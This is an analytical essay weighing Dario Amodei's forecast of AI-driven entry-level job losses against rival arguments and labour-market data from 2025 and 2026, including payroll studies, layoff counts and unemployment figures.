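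Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are weak evidence for Amodei's forecasts. Jack Dorsey, who cut 40% of the staff at the payments company Block in February 2026 and linked the cuts to AI, conceded that overhiring was partly to blame. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company's 14,000 job cuts in 2025 were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least".

But Andreessen's remark about December also implies that AI had since become good enough for at least some of these jobs, which weakens the case Sacks had made the previous August. Andreessen's estimate of overstaffing is also hard to reconcile with his own economic argument. A company overstaffed by 50% has 150 people doing the work of 100. If companies could always find useful work for spare staff, they would not be so overstaffed.

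On Lenny's Podcast, Andreessen argued that without AI the world would face "a future of depopulation", in which shrinking workforces and slow productivity growth held economies back. Briefly's *Marc Andreessen says the real crisis isn't AI job losses* notes that birth rates in much of the developed world are too low to keep populations stable. AI could well be useful for that reason in the long run, but the argument has little bearing on the period up to 2030, because everyone who will look for a first office job by then has already been born.

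Andreessen's colleague David George made the fullest version of the argument on 6 May 2026, in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (George, 2026). Like Huang, he accuses pessimists of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the assumption that the amount of work is fixed. If AI does 30 of an office's 100 hours of work, people are left with 70 only if the total stays at 100.

The more of the new work AI does, the more the total amount of work must grow to make up for AI's share. If AI does 30% of all work, the total has to reach 143 hours for people to keep their original 100. It has to double if AI does half, and grow tenfold if AI does 90%. So even if George is right that the amount of work is not fixed, people may still lose out. He admits in a footnote that demand for some things runs out, since few households want a third car, but he thinks it is absurd to say the same about demand for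 thinking.

George argues against the prospect of "economy-wide, permanent unemployment", which goes beyond Amodei's original forecast. He accepts that some jobs will disappear and that there will be "painful transitions". He also cites research suggesting that entry-level roles highly exposed to AI have become harder to find. He treats this as an exception in a labour market that has hardly changed overall, but Amodei's forecast is mainly about entry-level jobs.

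Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, expects what he calls a "Jevons employment effect", Fortune (2026) reported in April. Like Huang, he uses radiologists as his main example. "Reading scans is a task, not a job," he wrote in *The Radiologist Paradox* (Slok, 2026), where he also said that radiologists earn more than $500,000 a year and that their number is still growing. In *AI Will Create More Jobs, Not Fewer* (Slok, 2026), published on 1 June, he predicted more jobs in finance, consulting and law for the same reason.

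Radiologists are an unusual case because, unlike junior consultants, they are licensed doctors with years of specialist training. Hospitals cannot easily replace them, and new ones take years to train. Slok also points to call-centre staff, whose numbers have held up, but George cites official projections that customer service representative jobs will decline.

According to Fortune (2026), Slok has also said that "there is zero evidence of job losses because of AI". He cited figures from the payroll company ADP and argued that spending on AI is raising employment. Total employment is a poor test of whether junior office workers are losing jobs, because new construction jobs can offset those losses in the total.

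Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, responded on LinkedIn to Solomon's op-ed, betting that Solomon would be right. He wrote that someone from a few decades ago who saw how fast office work is now would have expected no jobs to be left, yet the opposite has happened.

### How far the historical analogy goes

Most of these arguments rely on history, as Huang's does. Growth in total employment is good evidence against the idea that automation must cause permanent unemployment, but it does not show what happened to the people who lost their jobs.

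George uses the example of US travel agencies, where employment has halved since 2000. He says the agents found work elsewhere, and his evidence is that the share of all Americans in work, adjusted for age, is about the same as in 2000. But that share would look the same if some former agents had retired early or taken worse jobs while younger people filled better ones. He adds that average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% to 99% of the average for all workers. That may mean the agents who stayed got raises, but the average would also rise if agencies had mainly cut their lowest-paid staff.

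He also writes that the economy lost about one million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts after spreadsheets arrived. The combined number of jobs rose, but a 50-year-old bookkeeper did not necessarily become an analyst. Solomon acknowledges that the opening of global trade in manufacturing 25 to 30 years ago "dislocated a number of people", and hopes the country will handle the next disruption better.

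The effect on workers also depends on how quickly a technology spreads. According to George, only 5% of American factories powered their machines with electricity around 1900, and by 1930 electricity supplied almost 80% of manufacturing power. Many workers can retire over 30 years and their children can train for something else, but when the change takes five years, most of the people affected are still in the middle of their careers.

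The analogy is weakest if AI can also do the new jobs. The economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses, a comparison that Fortune takes up. Demand for transport grew enormously in the 20th century, but engines replaced horses and did the additional work too. Farmhands fared better because tractors could not do factory or office jobs.

Anton Korinek, an economist who studies advanced AI, made a similar point to the New York Times in February 2026. If the pursuit of AGI succeeds, he said, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution", and "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, contrasts these remarks with George's essay, although Korinek made them three months before it appeared. None of George's examples answers the objection, because none involves a machine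 that could do most of the jobs people moved into. But Korinek's conclusion depends on AGI being achieved, and it would support Amodei's timetable only if that happened by about 2030.

### Changes of position

On 26 May 2026 Altman told Matt Comyn, chief executive of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, that he was "delighted to be wrong". Altman had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. Rogelberg calls this a reversal of Altman's warnings in June 2025.

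Altman's view changed less than his admission suggests. In June 2025 he said that AI could already do an entry-level employee's tasks, according to Fortune (2025), and that many jobs would go away. But that month he also rejected Amodei's forecast and said people would always find new things to do. By May 2026 he had lowered an estimate that was already below Amodei's. His admission is still useful evidence because he had expected visible losses within a year and did not see them.

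Altman also said he had tried letting AI answer his emails and Slack messages, then gone back to writing them himself because people care about dealing with each other. This is a weaker reason, since a chief executive's preferences are little evidence of whether a bank will keep its junior analysts. He defended his earlier warnings as a response to a real risk and said that what he had warned of might still happen.

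Rogelberg also counts Amodei as a convert because of remarks he made earlier in May and quickly qualified. But Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said at the Vatican in the same week as Altman's interview that AI might well "displace human labor at very large scale", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

### Commercial motives

Others in this dispute besides Huang and Amodei also gain if the public believes them. Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions of dollars in AI companies, and Lichtenberg points out that a public that sees AI as a job-killer may demand regulation and slow AI's adoption. The firm and its founders have spent $115 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to the left-wing outlet Common Dreams. Goldman Sachs earns fees when companies raise money, and AI companies need a lot of it. Sacks had less at stake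 than he might have, because his investment firm moved to sell its Meta and xAI holdings when he joined the White House.

An alarming claim advertises an AI company's product and attracts attention that a modest one would not. Employers can benefit too. Sophia Velastegui, Microsoft's former chief AI officer, told Axios that layoffs can offset the high cost of AI and that AI has become a convenient explanation for any staff cut.

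The same financial interest can lead a company either to stress job losses or to play them down. In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public, each at a valuation of about $1 trillion. Investors might pay more for a company whose product can replace expensive workers, while politicians might treat it more kindly if it promises to create jobs. Rogelberg's headline links the planned listings to softer talk about jobs, but Olah repeated Anthropic's warning while the company was preparing its own.

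People with similar interests have also reached opposite conclusions. Victor Lazarte of the venture capital firm Benchmark said in spring 2025 that AI is "fully replacing people", according to Davis, while Andreessen, also a venture capitalist, calls the fear baseless. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has predicted that AI could automate most white-collar work within 18 months.

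A speaker's motive is therefore weak evidence of whether a forecast is right, but it is a reason to discount claims that outsiders cannot check, such as Lightcap's account of what OpenAI's customers were doing, Huang's figure of half a million new jobs, or Amodei's description of how Anthropic's engineers work. Motive matters much less for George's reasoning about demand, which anyone can test, or for the number of people out of work, which neither side controls.

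## What the labour market has shown so far

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.2% in May 2025, when Axios published Amodei's forecast. But employment among young people has weakened in the occupations where AI can do most of the work, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

### Unemployment

Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, puts the unemployment rate in November at 4.03% before rounding, the lowest since January 2025. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment can stay low despite such weak hiring because the labour force is growing so slowly that the economy needs few new jobs to keep the rate steady. Rainey writes that the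 labour force shrank by a million over the past year. Berger attributes that figure to a change in the official population estimates and puts the true change at a gain of 337,000, compared with a gain of more than a million the year before. Either way, a low unemployment rate is weaker evidence of a good market for new graduates than it was a few years ago.

The unemployment rate is still far below Amodei's range. For it to reach 10% by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 10.2 million in 42 months. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI in the 42 months from May 2023 to October 2026. Even if none of those people had found another job, the pace would have to increase about fiftyfold.

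Goldman's count includes only layoffs that a company announced and blamed on AI. It misses jobs that disappear when people leave and aren't replaced, and it may include cuts that companies would have made anyway. Goldman also estimated in June 2026 that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by a net 11,000 jobs a month. Over a year that would be 132,000 jobs, or less than 0.1% of the labour force.

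The announced layoffs have not grown steadily either. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts employers announced that month. In October it recorded 1,265, the fewest of the year. Goldman's Sarah Dong nevertheless wrote in December that AI's effect had become "increasingly visible in recent months" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). She pointed to marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology.

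The national rate reflects everything that affects the economy, not just AI, so researchers often compare workers in AI-exposed occupations, where AI can do or already does a large share of the tasks, with workers in other occupations. A recession or a rise in interest rates should affect both groups, though not always equally, while AI should affect the exposed group more.

Anthropic published a study of this kind by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, its head of economics, in March 2026. They measured how much of each occupation's work people already use Claude to do, giving automated work twice the weight of work in which Claude assists a person. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75% of their tasks, while 30% of workers had none. The researchers used the government's household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among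 those with no coverage. The gap had barely changed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the small change could have been due to chance.

Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers. That quarter is about 43 million people, so roughly 400,000 of them could become unemployed before the study reliably detected it. The study would easily detect a shock on the scale Amodei predicted. If the most exposed tenth of workers all lost their jobs, unemployment in the exposed quarter would rise from 3% to 43%, and the national rate would rise to 13%. But the comparison would miss job losses that spread evenly, such as those in shops and restaurants whose customers had lost their pay.

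McCrory updated the analysis in July 2026 and again found that exposed workers had not fared worse. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, reports that McCrory expected AI to cause no noticeable rise in unemployment over the following year. McCrory's view is somewhat more credible because he works for Amodei and had no obvious reason to undercut him. McCrory was describing the present and the following year, and the period covered by Amodei's forecast had begun only two months earlier, so the tension between the two men is less sharp than Lichtenberg suggests. If McCrory is right about the year to July 2027, unemployment would have to climb from about 4% to 10% in the remaining 34 months for Amodei's forecast to come true.

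US productivity growth has also been far below the roughly 14% a year that Amodei's scenario of 20% unemployment and 10% economic growth would need. Output per hour grew by 2.0% a year from early 2022 to early 2026, up from 1.6% before the pandemic, according to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), a summary of McCrory's essay.

The Yale Budget Lab, a university research centre, reached a similar conclusion by another method. If AI were reorganising the economy, the mix of occupations should change unusually fast and a growing share of the unemployed should come from exposed jobs. The lab's 2025 study with the Brookings Institution, a think tank, found neither, as NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reported. By June 2026 turnover between occupations was still stable, as was the time people from highly exposed jobs spent unemployed,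 according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. Kelly (2026), in *One chart shows AI's jobs impact*, adds that the researchers found AI's effect so far similar to the early internet's. That comparison supports Huang only if AI keeps spreading and improving at the internet's pace, which Amodei denies.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

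The best-known evidence for Amodei's view comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used ADP payroll records up to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a large language model could speed up and divided them into five groups.

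Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the exposed groups grew by about 10%.

Neither the 11% fall nor the 19% shortfall is close to the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs that Amodei predicted. But the shortfall is widening; it was 15% in July 2025. At the same rate it would reach about 36% by May 2030, which would be a severe loss for young graduates but still less than half.

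Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates, which began to rise a few months before ChatGPT came out. The Stanford team tested this and other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike on each factor. The table shows, in percentage points, how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth. The team prefers the sample of firms it could follow from 2018.

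| Differences taken into account | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −19 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −17 |
| Remote work | −15 | −19 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −6 |
| All three | −8 | −5 |

By this measure, which is based on data from before 2020, interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Education explains much more. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved in one sample and fell by two-thirds in the other, and it was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't show which explanation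 is right.

The timing is also hard to explain by AI alone. Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic but began losing that advantage in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. By late 2022 they were back where they had been in 2018 and 2019. The decline then continued for over three years, which is harder to explain as a return to normal.

ADP's customers may also not be typical of employers in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the survey, which could have been chance. The payroll sample contains few very small firms, so some young people may have found jobs in exposed occupations at businesses it doesn't cover.

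Other researchers have found a similar decline. Massenkoff and McCrory found that 22- to 25-year-olds were 14% less likely to start a job in an occupation highly exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a result they call "just barely" statistically significant. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites research that found hiring of exposed young workers fell in the US and the UK.

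Older workers have been affected too. Goldman found in October 2026 that AI layoffs hit workers aged 35 and older hardest, and that finding a new job took about five weeks longer, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026). This is consistent with the Stanford findings because Goldman studied people who had lost jobs, while most of the harm to young people comes from jobs they never got.

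### Missing hires

A company can shrink its junior staff without laying anyone off. Suppose an accounting firm has 100 junior employees, and 25 leave or are promoted each year. If it hires only 15 replacements, it will have 90 juniors a year later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this pattern in the payroll data. Young workers in AI-exposed occupations were no more likely to leave or lose their jobs than before, but employers hired fewer of them.

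The ten people the accounting firm didn't hire could appear in the official figures in several ways:

- If they take other work, perhaps in a café, the government counts them as employed.
- If they stay at university or stop looking, they are outside the labour force.
- If they keep looking, they count as unemployed. But people who have never had a job have no previous occupation, so a study that sorts the unemployed by their last job can't place them in the exposed group.

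The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 778,000 people looking for their first job in October 2026, about 11% of the unemployed. It also counted 6.0 million people outside the labour force who wanted a job, about the same as in May 2025. If AI were driving very large numbers of graduates to stop looking for work, the second figure should have risen, though it leaves out those who have gone back to university and don't currently want a job.

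Missing hires could therefore far outnumber layoffs without moving the unemployment rate much. Suppose US employers had left 1.5 million junior office jobs unfilled, about seven times Goldman's count of layoffs. If everyone who would have filled them were unemployed, the rate would be about 0.9 percentage points higher. The rise would be smaller if some of them took other work or stopped looking. Recent figures for office work as a whole are more encouraging. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting, consulting, temp agencies and waste management, have added 269,000 jobs since a low in October 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That total doesn't show how many of the jobs went to junior staff.

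### Hiring at companies that use AI

Huang's claim that companies using AI grow faster and hire more people is hard to test by comparing them with companies that don't use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that companies that choose AI already differ from the rest, and that researchers measure their use of it poorly. A company may also stop hiring before it adopts AI because it expects to need fewer people. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), a monthly report from a workforce data company, calls separating such anticipation from actual adoption a central challenge.

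The broadest available comparison is evidence against Huang's view. Goldman found that outside manufacturing, the parts of the economy that use AI most have had weaker job growth and higher unemployment, a relationship it called statistically significant. But the comparison is between industries, not individual companies. Technology firms use AI heavily and also overhired during the pandemic, so correcting that overhiring may explain part of the relationship.

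The Stanford data give Huang some support, because the effect on employment depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those in which they mostly work with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the first group but not consistently in the second. Workers over 40 did slightly better where people mostly worked with Claude. Huang's example of an engineer whom AI frees to solve problems fits these older workers better than new graduates.

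Job advertisements give a mixed picture. Indeed's data show rising demand for software engineers, who are among the workers most exposed to AI. Across all occupations, however, Revelio Labs found a 29% gap in postings between the most and least exposed in September 2026. The gap was 40% in July, and such a large change in two months makes it a poor guide to lasting change in the labour market.

The evidence supports Huang better on construction. Goldman estimates that construction employment connected with data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the trend in the rest of the industry, up from an estimate of 212,000 in June 2026. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs leaves more than 100,000 jobs, but this isn't a reliable measure of AI's net effect because the layoff figure omits hires that were never made, the construction figure is an estimate relative to a trend, and much of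 the building work is temporary. The construction jobs also come from spending on AI, so they don't show that companies hire more people once they start using it.

### What 18 months can show

Eighteen months after Amodei made his forecast, only the first six months of its window have passed. The evidence so far counts against the early part of his range, and 10% unemployment in 2026 was always the most extreme reading of "one to five years". How much it counts against the later part depends on why the effect has been small.

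Slow adoption is one possible reason. Only 25.0% of US workplaces use AI, according to the Census Bureau survey that Goldman cites, although that is 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier. Massenkoff and McCrory found that language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but that people were using Claude for only 33% of them. Huang could take this as evidence that work is hard to automate outside a laboratory, while Amodei could answer that most of the impact is still to come, even if AI stops improving.

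McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged", meaning AI is excellent at some tasks and unreliable at others that seem no harder. He found no occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue in which Claude handles every task. He also estimates that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. If job losses rose in proportion to AI output, growth this fast should already have made them obvious.

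But Amodei does not expect employment to fall in proportion to the work machines can do. As in his account of farming, he expects most people to keep their jobs until machines can do nearly all of it. Huang also expects people to keep their jobs, so under both arguments the labour market should be fairly calm at this stage. McCrory acknowledges that the outlook could change if AI begins to automate innovation, though he thinks a few tasks that are hard to automate could still hold that back.

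Economic conditions may also be hiding part of the effect. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a finding by Goldman's Joseph Briggs that companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns. The US has not had a recession since ChatGPT came out, so the figures to date all come from a period when companies had less reason to make such cuts. In a recession, the layoffs could come much faster, and it would be harder to tell which of them AI had caused.
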